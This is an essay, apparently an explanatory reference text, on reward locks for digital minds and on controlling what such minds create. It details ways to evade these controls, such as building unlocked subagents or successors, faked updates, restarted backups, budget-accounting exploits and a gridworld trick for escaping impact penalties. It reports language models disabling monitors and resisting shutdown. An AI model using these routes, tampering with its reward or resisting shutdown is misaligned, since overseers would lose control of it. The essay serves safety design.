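# Enforcing reward locks by controlling compute and the creation of new minds

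## Reward locks and how a new mind can get around them

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, so someone with access to the machine can copy, pause or edit it. Such a mind would probably have a reward system, which scores outcomes or experiences and so shapes what the mind pursues. A mind able to edit its own software might edit this system to give itself high scores without achieving what the scores are meant to track. This is usually called wireheading. A reward lock protects against wireheading by preventing a mind from editing a given part of its own reward system, even if it can edit everything else about itself.

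A mind with a reward lock may be able to get around it by building another mind without one. One answer is to control what a mind can create. The machine running the mind could cap the computation that the mind and its descendants use (a quota) or supervise each new process the mind starts. An outside authority could require a licence for each new mind and keep a registry of minds that no mind can alter. Nobody has built minds of this kind, so the arguments for and against these controls rest on theory, toy models and analogies with operating systems and current agent software.

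### A waterworks mind with one locked part

A digital mind that runs a city's waterworks might have a reward component that reads the meters at the end of each day and scores the day between 0 and 1, with higher scores when more clean water reached people's homes. The mind can rewrite its planner, its memory, and its models of pumps and weather, but it can only read the reward component. The host, meaning the hardware and system software that run the mind and that the mind cannot alter, blocks every attempt to write to that component.

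Receiving rewards may give a new mind a reason to get around a reward lock. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that receives a large reward for pleasing its makers may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them. No observation can refute this conclusion, which gives the agent a reason to interfere with the supply of its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a cruder case in animals. Researchers put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains and gave the rats a button to activate it. The rats pressed the button and forgot to eat and sleep.

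The same paper distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can change its reward function, which is the program that turns information about the world into a score, or it can change the information that reaches the program. A lock on the reward component addresses only the first kind. Even with a perfect lock, the waterworks mind could pump the same tankful of water past the meters all day and get a full score, which is also wireheading.

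### Why the lock stays behind

A lock like this one forbids a process from writing to a particular stretch of memory. When the waterworks mind writes a new program, it writes somewhere else, so the rule doesn't apply. The new program could contain the whole planner, the memory and the models, with the reward component replaced by a single line that returns 1 every day. Running the program creates an unlocked mind, meaning a successor, subagent or copy that lacks its maker's lock, even though the maker never edited its own reward system.

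The mind in the example already has the skill to do this. A mind that can rewrite nearly all of itself knows how its parts fit together and can build working versions of them. Hiding the reward component from it wouldn't help much, since a new mind built without the lock doesn't need the original component.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points to a more general reason. Traditional theories of rational action place the agent outside its environment, like a person who acts on a video game only through the controller. A real agent is inside its environment and made of the same kind of parts. Its power to edit itself is therefore not separate from its power to edit the world, and if it is banned from using one, it can still get much the same effect through the other.

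The designers could define the lock more broadly, so that the mind may not run *any* mind without the locked component. They would then be controlling what the mind makes rather than protecting a piece of memory.

### A successor, a copy, a subagent

Suppose the waterworks mind builds a successor, hands over the pumps, the budget and the computing time, and switches itself off. If the successor has no lock, an unlocked mind now runs the city's water. The old mind may have built it for reasons unrelated to easy reward, such as wanting a more capable operator before next year's drought, and the lock may be awkward to reproduce in the new design. Demski and Garrabrant call the underlying problem robust delegation. Each mind has all the power in a different sense, the maker because it decides exactly what to build and the successor because it is much more intelligent. They consider it an open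 problem how the maker can make sure that the successor respects its goals.

A mind might also get around a reward lock by making a copy that it regards as itself. It duplicates everything but the locked component, starts the duplicate, and looks forward to the duplicate's perfect days as if they were its own. Whether it is right to do so is a question about identity, and an unusually pressing one for software. Demski and Garrabrant raise a related question about decisions. An agent with an exact double might think it controls both bodies or only one, depending on what it counts as "yourself".

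Designers can also settle this in how they build the agent. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) describes an agent that may copy itself to improve its chances at a task. The running costs of all the copies are added together, but only the best copy's return counts toward success. Under similar accounting, an unlocked copy's perfect scores would determine the whole group's result, minus the cost of running that copy.

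A subagent works for its maker while the maker continues to run, and the waterworks mind could build one to open the lock from outside. If the host's rule restricts only the waterworks mind, the subagent may be free to write to the reward component. If the rule covers every process on the machine, the subagent has to go through people or equipment, for instance by getting a false maintenance update approved. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues describes a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. The agent works out how to design its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum. The motive for building a subagent is the plainest of all, because the maker's own score goes up whether or not it regards the subagent as itself.

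### Which minds would want to

The motives depend on how a mind values its future. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formally studied which agents would change their own goals if they could. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function here is a rule that scores each course of events between 0 and 1. Each further step into the future is discounted by a factor γ, which is less than 1. The model deliberately overstates the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time.

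This gives three types of agent, which differ in the utility function they use to judge the future and in whether they foresee that a changed self will act differently.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future choices to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have at the time | its present policy, though the result is the same with its future one | rewrites its goal so that everything gets full marks |
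| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | has no preference, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have at the time | makes only harmless changes |

The hedonistic agent values a plan at u₂ + γu₃ + γ²u₄ + …, where each term is the score given by whatever utility function is in force at that time. If it installs a function that always returns 1, the sum is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). No plan can score higher, so installing that function is optimal. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it submit a command to set its own utility to 1. From then on, it acts only to prevent anyone from changing it back.

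An ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that involve the same moves in the world but different changes to itself, so it may turn itself into anything, including a broken machine. A realistic agent that finds the chess bug leaves it alone, because it can see that a future self that gets full marks for any move would win fewer games, and it currently cares about winning games. The general proof applies this reasoning one step at a time. If a next policy would do worse by the original utility function, the action that selects it has a lower value, so an agent that starts out optimal never selects it. The policy it does select is therefore also optimal by that function, and the same argument applies at the next step.

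The paper acknowledges that this result has limits. The result assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. The agent can also still tamper with the chess program instead of itself. The paper uses "wireheading" only for tampering of this kind, which alters incoming evidence or reward. And a realistic agent whose original utility function was a mistake will resist its designers' attempts to correct that function.

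The lock on the waterworks mind matters most if that mind is hedonistic or ignorant, because a realistic mind that understood the consequences would leave its reward component alone anyway.

The model covers a mind's changes to itself, so applying it to the building of other minds takes some argument. Little is needed for a successor, because the mathematics doesn't distinguish an altered self from a replacement that acts in its place. A hedonistic mind that treats the successor's scores as its own later scores therefore has the same reason to install the function that always returns 1. An ignorant mind might carelessly copy the parts it can edit and start the result without asking how a mind without the locked part will behave. The realistic mind asks how much water the successor will deliver, and wouldn't build one that is content to deliver none. But it doesn't value the lock itself. It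 would fit one if it feared that the successor might drift, and might well leave it out if the lock had drawbacks and the successor looked trustworthy.

With a copy that runs *alongside* its maker, the sums change. Take γ = 0.9 and suppose that the locked waterworks mind expects to score 0.6 every day. Its future is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. An unlocked copy that scores 1 every day has a future worth 10. Let w be the weight that the maker gives to the copy's reward, from 0 for a stranger's to 1 for its own. Let b be whatever comes back to the maker in its own score, and c the cost of building and running the copy. Then the maker's future with the copy is worth

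6 + 10w + b − c

and building the copy pays only if 10w + b is greater than c. If w and b are both zero, the copy is a pure loss. A mind that seeks only its own reward has no use for someone else's bliss.

A reward-seeking mind gains from an unlocked copy only if it counts the copy's reward as its own or receives something back. A copy that gives itself full reward whatever happens is unlikely to give anything back. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, such an agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards. The maker would do better to build a subagent that gets part of its reward when the maker's lock opens. If that works at once, the value of the maker's own future rises from 6 to 10, so b is 4, and the subagent is worth building if making it uses up less than 4 of that value. The maker gains from the subagent's work on the lock, whether or not it counts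 the subagent's reward as its own.

### Why a mind might not pass a safeguard on

Perhaps the designers could give the mind a reason to put the lock into whatever it builds. The closest thing to a worked attempt concerns a different safeguard, the off switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what utility function would make an agent accept shutdown, and set out five requirements:

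1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Apart from this, it pursues its normal goal.

Shutdown depends on the agent obeying a command, while a reward lock holds whether or not the agent cooperates. A mind could have either safeguard without the other. Both face the problem in the fourth requirement, that a safeguard on the maker must also be present in what the maker builds.

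Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference, a technique from their co-author Stuart Armstrong, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The agent has a normal utility function that applies if nobody presses the button and a shutdown utility function that applies if somebody does. To keep the agent from steering towards either case, the designers add a correction to the shutdown utility. The correction equals the normal utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button, minus the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. Both cases are then worth the same to the agent, so it has no reason to spend resources on changing the odds of a press.

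The balance has a harmful side effect. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to start a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. The software can either stop the machines safely at shutdown or ignore the button. In an example with invented numbers, software that ignores the button gives a normal utility of 100 and a shutdown utility of −1,000, because machines that can't be stopped are a disaster at shutdown. Software that stops the machines takes slightly longer to write, so it gives a normal utility of 99.9 and a shutdown utility of 0.

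With the disobedient software, the correction is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, and the agent's total after a press is −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. With the obedient software, the correction and the total are both 99.9, so the agent picks the disobedient software. It would make the same choice if the disaster were a million times worse, because the correction would grow by the same amount. The general theorem is that the agent will not give up any normal utility, however little, for the sake of shutdown behaviour in its creations.

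Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, report that a later variant, causal indifference, strikes a better balance. The agent considers its utility as if someone had set the instruction from outside, so it has a reason to be ready for every instruction and to avoid building subagents that ignore shutdown. But it has no reason to keep the human properly informed, and by Carey and Everitt's count, no algorithm had yet met all the criteria that Soares and colleagues set out.

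Soares and colleagues also leave open how much time and effort an agent should put into passing the safeguard on. Making no effort leads to the failure with the machinery, but an agent that does whatever it takes might waste valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. A designer who wants the waterworks mind to value locks in its successors would have to choose an amount somewhere in between, and the work on shutdown offers no formula for it.

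### Armstrong's gridworld

Carey and Everitt include subagents in their definition of shutdown, which requires that the AI system *and any subagents* have stopped. In theory, this prevents the system from getting around shutdown by creating a subagent. A rule that refers only to the first agent leaves that option open, as Armstrong showed in 2020 with a robot on a small grid.

The robot moves one square per turn. It earns a reward of 1 when any robot first reaches a blue button in the east, discounted by γ for each turn taken. Three pieces lie next to the robot, which it can assemble into a second robot, the subagent. The first robot's power depends on its distance from a red button. When it is d squares away, its power is γ^d, the discounted value of walking there directly. At the start, d is 8. An impact penalty, meant to keep the robot from changing its situation too much, applies whenever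 its power rises above what it would have been if the robot had never moved.

The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. A robot that wants to avoid the penalty must stay at least eight squares from the red button, so it takes a winding corridor that needs 28 turns. The subagent can take the short route in 9. With γ at 0.95, and before counting the turns spent on assembly, the short route earns a reward of about 0.63 and the corridor about 0.24. Building the subagent earns more as long as assembly takes fewer than 19 turns. The penalty is still zero when the subagent passes one step from the red button, because the formula measures how quickly the first robot could get there, and that robot is still at its starting square, eight steps away.

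If the subagent would obey when the first robot shouted "go south", the first robot could have the red button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would count that ability. The first robot therefore has to give up some control. It builds the subagent without legs, fixes its program, and only then attaches the legs. The program makes the subagent do nothing until it sees that the first robot is not heading for the red button. After that, the subagent can act freely, and although it is able to press the button, it must not do so.

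Another common version of the penalty removes even that restriction. It compares each turn with what would have happened if the first robot had done nothing on that turn. Once the subagent exists, the first robot does nothing from then on, so the two outcomes are always identical and the subagent can do as it likes. The trick doesn't work against every penalty. One that punishes the first robot for *losing* power still restricts that robot, even if it creates a subagent.

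Armstrong gives the general argument in *In theory*. The maker builds a subagent that would dismantle itself if the maker ever pursued the goal that the penalty uses to measure power. The penalty is calculated on the assumption that the maker does pursue that goal, so it comes out as if the subagent didn't exist. The maker never actually pursues it, so the subagent stays. It is less certain whether an agent could build such a subagent piece by piece without triggering the penalty along the way, and Armstrong calls this the part of the argument most open to criticism.

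An impact penalty differs from a reward lock in that it lowers a score, while a lock blocks edits. But both apply only to one particular agent, so the penalty doesn't constrain the subagent, just as the lock on the waterworks mind wouldn't constrain a copy made without one.

The obvious fix is to count a subagent's powers as belonging to the agent that made it. That requires someone to recognise the subagent, and Armstrong remarks in *In theory* that detecting subagents is a hard problem. The difficulty appears in his gridworld, where the object that rolls down the short corridor to the blue button could be a boulder that the robot has pushed. Asking what the boulder could have done if it had decided to go south makes little sense, yet a subagent with a fixed program is just as unable to turn. The waterworks mind routinely writes controllers for its pumps. Most of them are timers, but one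 might contain a planner with its own reward component.

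## Limiting what a mind can create instead of what it wants

Designers who can't count on a mind to pass on its lock can try to control what it creates. They need a guarantee that covers every mind that will ever run on their machines, including those that other minds will design several generations from now. Such a guarantee naturally takes the form of an induction, in which something is true at the start and no later step can make it false.

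### The guarantee and its premises

The induction needs three premises:

1. Every mind that is running at the start has a lock.
2. Every mind that a locked mind creates has a lock.
3. No mind loses its lock later.

Suppose every mind is locked at some moment and then something changes. Minds that were already running keep their locks, because no mind loses one. Any new mind is locked too, because only locked minds existed to make it, and they make only locked minds. Every mind is therefore still locked, and the same reasoning applies to every later change.

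To secure the starting point, a licensing authority would check each of the first minds and enter it in the registry. Stored minds are easy to miss. A backup that predates the locks isn't running at the start, so the first premise doesn't cover it, but restarting it a year later would put an unlocked mind on the machine. The host therefore has to treat restarting a stored mind as creating a new one.

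The premise about creation holds only if two controls work together. Under supervised creation, a mind can't start a process itself and must ask the host, which consults the mind's grant, the record of what that mind may do. The licence check then establishes whether the new mind has a lock. Both controls are needed because the waterworks mind could avoid even a perfect check by starting a program without submitting it, and perfect supervision wouldn't help if the authority couldn't recognise a missing lock.

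This premise covers only minds created by locked minds, but minds can also come from other sources. A technician might install one, or a simple timer might unpack a file and run it. If even one mind is unlocked, the guarantee no longer covers any of its descendants. It would be safer, though harder, to require a lock on every mind that starts on the host, whoever or whatever started it. The host would then check an unlocked mind's creations like any others.

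Locks can also fail after a mind has started, through a hardware fault, a bad maintenance update or an attack. The registry lists which lock each mind should have, so an inspector can check each mind against it. But with weekly inspections, a mind could still run unlocked for most of a week, and the premise that no mind loses its lock would be false during that time.

No real check is perfect, and small error rates add up. If one creation in 1,000 yields an unlocked mind, and the errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 creations all yield locked minds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Quotas are meant for this situation because they limit how much computation an unlocked mind and its descendants can use before somebody finds them, though they don't restore the missing lock.

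### Three conditions on the host

The guarantee fails if a mind can get past the host. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out conditions for a mechanism that has to withstand an attacker who is already inside the system. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them could write and run their own programs. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the user may do. Any mechanism that does this checking has to meet three conditions:

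- The system always invokes it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson's example of a failure was Honeywell's HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, the operating system was also far too big to be the checking mechanism itself, and several test attacks on it had already succeeded.

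Anderson wrote about people and files, so applying the conditions to minds is an analogy. A host would repeat the mistake in GCOS III if it checked every request to spawn a mind but let its backup tool restart stored minds unchecked. By Anderson's reasoning, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must be tamper-proof and verifiable. The same would apply to a tool that moves minds between machines, or a debugger that can load new code into a running process. Nested execution is a harder case, because a mind running inside another process's computations may never make a request that the host could check.

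Anderson notes in the study's second volume that tampering includes changes made by hand as well as by program. A false maintenance update to the host would therefore count, even if a technician installed it. By definition, a mind can't alter its host, but engineers still have to ensure this in practice.

The size condition may be the hardest to meet. A short program can check that a licence is valid, but working out whether an arbitrary program contains a mind, and whether that mind's reward component is properly locked, could take a very large program or even another mind. The designers could leave that judgement to the authority, to be made elsewhere, and have the host only refuse to start anything without a valid licence. The host then stays small enough to verify, but if the authority mistakenly licenses an unlocked mind, the host will run it.

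Anderson also warned that designers have little chance of making a system secure if they add security afterwards. But he thought an existing machine could be made reasonably safe if its users could only submit queries, not write programs. A mind that only answered questions would be easier to contain for the same reason. The waterworks mind writes controllers for its pumps, so it needs the programming access that Anderson found hardest to secure.

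### Changing the motive

The rival approach is to build a mind that has no reason to create an unlocked one. Its most developed form concerns corrigibility. A corrigible agent doesn't try to avoid shutdown or changes to its goal when these come through designated channels. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one.

In Hudson's example, a robot heading for a target has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A button off to one side disables the requests. The table gives invented values for the robot's choices before and after the transformation.

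| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept requests | 5 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 8 | 9 |

Under the original goal, the robot goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designers ban refusal, the robot presses the button first, because that is the best remaining choice, worth 8. If they reward it for accepting shutdown, it may go back over the tile to trigger a shutdown request.

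Hudson's method starts by letting the agent refuse at no cost, which makes the detour to the button a waste of time. It then pays the agent for each action as if it had refused, whether or not it did, and adds a small bonus for accepting:

R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ·[i = 1]

Here s is the situation, a₀ is an action combined with refusal, and a₁ is the same action combined with acceptance. Q is the value of the action and everything after it under the original goal, and δ is the bonus, which is 1 in the table. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward, so whether its goal survives doesn't affect its choice. Its best choice is now to go straight to the target and accept any request.

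Hudson tested the idea by giving three language models coding tasks they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to do this. When also told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time on average. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, the figure fell to 1%. The result is encouraging, but neither this experiment nor Hudson's two gridworld experiments involved an agent that builds another.

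For that case, Hudson offers a purely theoretical extension. The agent can also refuse updates for all its secondary agents, meaning its subagents, its successors and any agents they create. A subagent that accepts updates is then worth as much to its maker as one that resists them. Resistant subagents might still be easier to build, so Hudson adds a penalty for any action that creates an agent without the safeguard. The penalty is larger than the difference between the best and worst values available. If those values run from 0 to 10, a penalty of 11 makes even the best penalized action worse than the worst permitted one.

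This is the opposite of the agent with the construction machinery, which would give up nothing to preserve shutdown in what it built. Hudson's theorem also guarantees no loss of performance until somebody requests an update. But that loss is measured against a goal that already includes the penalty, so it doesn't count whatever the agent gives up by building only corrigible agents.

The extension assumes that the set of actions that create non-corrigible agents is known. Hudson leaves a general definition to others and suggests that, in the short term, the set could consist of actions that train a neural network on a non-corrigible goal. The basic transformation is attractive because nobody has to list all the ways to block an update, and the extension loses much of this advantage by requiring a list for new agents. A version for reward locks would need a list of actions that create unlocked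 minds, and the host needs much the same knowledge. Armstrong's gridworld, where a subagent could be mistaken for a boulder, suggests that such a list would be hard to write.

The transformation may also help with reward locks, because the agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. The action therefore can't affect that reward by changing the reward system. A waterworks mind with a goal like this would gain nothing by building a subagent to open its lock, because the reward for doing so would already have been given. This works only if the original goal places no value on the state of the agent's own goal, and if training produces a mind that cares only about the immediate reward. Hudson considers that a reasonable default assumption but doesn't claim to be certain.

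### Holtman's emergent incentive

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, suggests that agents will usually have their own reason to build subagents they can stop. In his simulation, an agent runs a car factory, and people can press a button to end the production of petrol cars. The agent can build a second assembly line run by a subagent that either obeys or ignores a stop signal, and both versions cost the same.

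One version of Holtman's agent is indifferent between building a subagent that can be stopped and one that can't. Another version receives a penalty of 10,000 whenever its prospects after a button press fall below a set level, and it builds the subagent that can be stopped. But its score after a press counts only finished cars, so it would still have no reason to avoid building an unstoppable subagent that makes only petrol engines.

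Holtman deals with such cases by appealing to uncertainty. An agent in an unpredictable world doesn't know exactly which subgoals it will pursue later, so it gains from subagents it can stop and redirect. He doesn't derive this incentive in general. His proof of corrigibility assumes it will be strong enough, and he welcomes additional safety layers. One of his suggestions is to arrange the market for components so that subagents with a stop function are always the cheapest to build.

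The argument applies only partly to reward locks. It gives the maker a reason to keep control of its subagent, but a waterworks mind that builds a subagent to open the mind's own lock would also want that subagent to be obedient. A maker that switches itself off has no later use for control over its successor. The incentive helps most when the subagent has useful work to do and the maker worries that the subagent will start rewarding itself instead, because a lock on the subagent would then serve the maker's own interests.

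Holtman's simulations also suggest that an agent can be bribed to give up a motive. A visitor offers the agent free cars if it removes the part of its reward function that keeps it corrigible. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. If the penalty is raised further, the agent may spend heavily on protection against giant meteorites, and anyone who threatens to alter its reward function can extort cars from it. A host that refuses every unlicensed process can't be bribed this way, although the people who run it might be.

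### Why blocking channels may not be enough

Soares and colleagues raise an objection that applies to controls on creation. They considered adding penalties for deception, for blocking the shutdown button and for building agents without buttons. But an agent that still has a reason to deceive its programmers will look for ways to influence them that don't count as deception. They argue that programming a computer to run such a search is already a mistake, even if the designers expect the search to fail. They compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They consider it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot".

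Quotas, supervised creation and licences all block channels in this sense. In the earlier example, opening the lock is worth 4 to the waterworks mind. The controls can make opening it harder or close off particular routes, but they don't change that value. The mind therefore has the same reason to look for a route that the designers missed, and it may be better than they are at finding one.

The objection also applies to Hudson's extension, because it includes a penalty for creating the wrong kind of agent. The extension avoids part of the objection by first removing most of what the agent would gain from such a subagent, so the penalty only has to outweigh the remaining benefits, such as the subagent being easier to build. But an agent could still get that benefit by finding an action that isn't on the list.

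It is unclear how often a mind would run such a search. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the evidence for dangerous resistance to shutdown is weaker than many people claim. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, so it won't necessarily resist shutdown just because resistance would serve one of them. By the same reasoning, a mind that would get more reward from opening its lock might still leave it alone because it cares about other things. This is less reassuring for a purely hedonistic mind, which has no other goals to hold it back.

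Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who told thirteen language models partway through a set of maths problems that their next step would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. After a clear instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. Unclear instructions may therefore explain much of the original result. None of these models had a reward lock, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about minds that have one.

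### Controls as a second line of defence

One reply to Soares and colleagues is that designers should try both to shape the mind's motives and to control what it creates, because they can't be sure that shaping its motives has worked. Holtman calls for a layered approach because people may not survive discovering a loophole in an agent's goal, even if the agent would let them fix it. Hudson says that corrigibility is "not a panacea", because an agent may do significant damage before anyone can request an update. A licence check happens before the new mind runs, and so before it can do any damage.

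The reply is strongest for minds that don't want to resist. An ignorant mind that left out the lock by accident, or a realistic one that left it out for convenience, isn't looking for a way past the host, so refusing it a licence and telling it the lock is missing could be enough.

Attempts to shape motives also need some outside barriers. Hudson's transformation doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates if it loses nothing by doing so, so the designers have to make sure it would lose something. Holtman wants disabling the stop button to take substantial physical resources. In one of his designs, a remote centre keeps sending signed messages that let the agent continue with its normal goal, and the agent treats silence as a button press. To fake the messages, it would have to break the encryption or attack the centre. A host that supervises the creation of minds could make it similarly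 hard to build an unlocked one.

The reply is weaker against the kind of mind that Soares and colleagues considered. Suppose the attempt to shape motives fails for one mind in 10, and the controls fail for one in 20. If the failures were independent, both would happen for one mind in 200. But minds with the wrong motives are the ones that will search for a way past the controls. If their search succeeds half the time, both defences fail for one mind in 20. These numbers are invented, but the controls are likely to be weakest when the attempt to shape motives has already failed, and more so as minds become more capable.

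Effective controls can also hide what a mind wants. A mind that wants to build an unlocked copy but sees no safe opportunity may leave the same record as a mind that has no interest in one. Anderson similarly pointed out that when a team hired to break into a computer fails, its employer still doesn't know whether the system is secure. Designers who saw no unlocked minds for ten years might conclude that the minds they had built were trustworthy and give them larger quotas, even though the designers had learned little about what those minds would do with more freedom.

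Soares and colleagues think a failure to produce corrigible agents is reason enough to give up on a project. By that standard, designers shouldn't run a mind they believe would resist them, even with controls on what it can create. The controls are only a safeguard in case the designers are wrong about a mind they have good reason to trust.

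## Compute quotas for a mind and its descendants

Unlike a licence check, a quota doesn't require anyone to recognise a mind. A host that only counts computation treats a pump timer and an unlocked mind the same way, so a quota can't keep out an unlocked mind small enough to fit within it.

### What the host counts

Operations, memory and running time need separate limits because none of these limits can replace the others. A thousand paused minds perform no operations but take up a lot of memory, while a small program can run for years in very little memory. A quota on operations can be a total that the mind uses up as it works, or a rate that renews every second. A process uses memory only temporarily and releases it when it ends. A limit on running time sets when the process must stop.

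Current agent software mostly counts coarser things. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that controls which tools a language model can use at each stage of a task. The library counts tool calls, US dollars and tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents that can change themselves, also covers processor time, peak memory and the bytes an agent reads from and writes to files. For a digital mind, processor time would matter more than tool calls, because it could run a second mind without calling any tool.

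The host has to do the counting and keep the balance where the mind can't access it. If the balance were a number in the mind's own memory, copying the mind would copy the allowance too. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, describes an object that holds a balance and that a program can pass on but can't duplicate. But the programming language enforces that rule, so a mind that can rewrite its own software could remove it. Concordat counts tokens and tool calls itself but relies on the application to report dollars, so an expense that the application leaves out doesn't count against the budget.

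### The conservation rule

Suppose the waterworks mind has a quota of 120 units of computation a second and creates ten children. If the host gave each child its own quota of 120, the family would have 1,320 units a second. A quota therefore limits a family only if each child's quota comes out of its parent's.

Let B be a mind's allowance, c the computation it uses itself, and B₁, B₂ and so on the allowances it gives to its children. The host enforces

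c + B₁ + B₂ + … ≤ B

by subtracting each child's allowance from what the parent has left. The children's allowances can then never add up to more than the parent had available.

This is enough to limit the whole family tree. A mind without children uses no more than its own allowance. If a mind has children but no grandchildren, the children together use at most B₁ + B₂ + …, the mind itself uses c, and the total is at most B. The same step applies to that mind's parent, and so on up to the first mind, so the whole tree stays within the first mind's allowance, however many generations it has. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) gives a proof of this kind for teams of coding agents, and *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a similar bound for a single batch of loans.

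For example, the waterworks mind might use 100 of its 120 units itself and give 15 to a subagent that looks for leaks. The subagent keeps 10 and gives 5 to a subagent of its own. The family uses 115 units in total, because the second subagent's 5 units are part of the first subagent's 15.

Sharma and Shah (2026) propose the same rule for software agents in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*. A child's budget can't exceed what its parent has left, and when a parent has several children at once, the limit applies to their combined budgets. The child's authority must also end no later than the parent's. These rules are part of an architecture whose performance Sharma and Shah don't claim to have demonstrated.

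Concordat shows how a small mistake can defeat the rule. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's. A child can't be unlimited in anything that its parent has a limit on. But version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 10 tool calls left could give its child −1,000 and end up with 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010. The two allowances still added up to 10, but the parent could make 1,010 calls because the child couldn't make negative calls to offset them. Version 0.0.4 fixed the fault. The library is only about 850 lines long, so even a host small enough for people to check completely, as Anderson's third condition requires, could contain an error that a mind might find before they do.

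The rule also assumes that each mind stays within its own allowance. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) tested budgets on a team of three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. The agents' allowances never added up to more than the team's total, but in one trial an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system stopped it. Ye and Tan treat this as evidence that enforcement works, which is fair for stopping a runaway research assistant, but under a quota on minds, a 40% overrun could be enough compute to run an unlocked mind.

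The overrun was possible because the system checked the budget only between actions, and nobody knows in advance how many tokens a model will use in one action. Concordat reduces the problem by limiting each model response to the tokens that remain. A host that counts processor time could go further and interrupt a mind partway through a thought.

Agent libOS instead charges each use of a resource to the process responsible and to all of its ancestors. Two children of a 120-unit mind may each have a limit of 80, but everything they use also lowers the parent's balance, so the family can't use more than 120 in total. This avoids leaving allowances idle with children that don't need them, but one child can use up what its parent and siblings were relying on. In a waterworks, an unlocked subagent could bring the locked mind to a halt this way, whereas under a split budget it could exhaust only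 its own share.

### Why the accounting must be atomic

Sharma and Shah require budget accounting to be atomic, which means that each operation happens completely or not at all, and no other operation can interrupt it. Suppose the waterworks mind has 20 units left and sends two requests at the same moment, each for a child with 20. If the host checks both requests before subtracting anything, it finds 20 units available each time and approves both, so the children hold 40 units between them. If the check and the subtraction are a single step, the host subtracts the 20 units for the first request before checking the second, which it then rejects.

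Agent libOS distinguishes a preliminary check from a reservation. The check rejects a request that can't fit within the quota but sets nothing aside. A reservation, made before an operation starts, sets aside the most that operation could use, and only this prevents the double approval.

Refunds can also lead to overspending. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a user who authorises two paid operations. A coordinating agent gives workers A and B the budget for one operation each. B spends its budget. A sends a payment request but receives no reply, so the coordinator eventually assumes that A has failed, takes back its budget and gives it to B. B spends that too, and then A's original payment goes through. Three payments have now been made, though the user authorised only two and each step looked reasonable at the time.

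Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep doubtful amounts in an account of their own. At every moment,

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

where "quarantined" covers operations that may or may not have happened, and "forfeited" covers amounts that the system has given up on and will never release. A quarantined amount becomes available again only with proof that nothing happened. The passage of time isn't proof.

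A host that runs minds on several machines would face the same problem. If it lost contact with the machine running a copy, waited an hour and returned the copy's share to the maker, the maker could start a second copy while the first was still running. Following Zhu and Wang, the host would keep counting the first copy against the family's quota until it could confirm that the copy had stopped. An honest mind whose subagent had crashed might then wait a long time to get its units back.

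Zhu and Wang also show that machines that can't communicate can't safely share a pool. Neither machine can detect whether the other has just used the last unit, so each needs its own share in advance.

### Telescript permits

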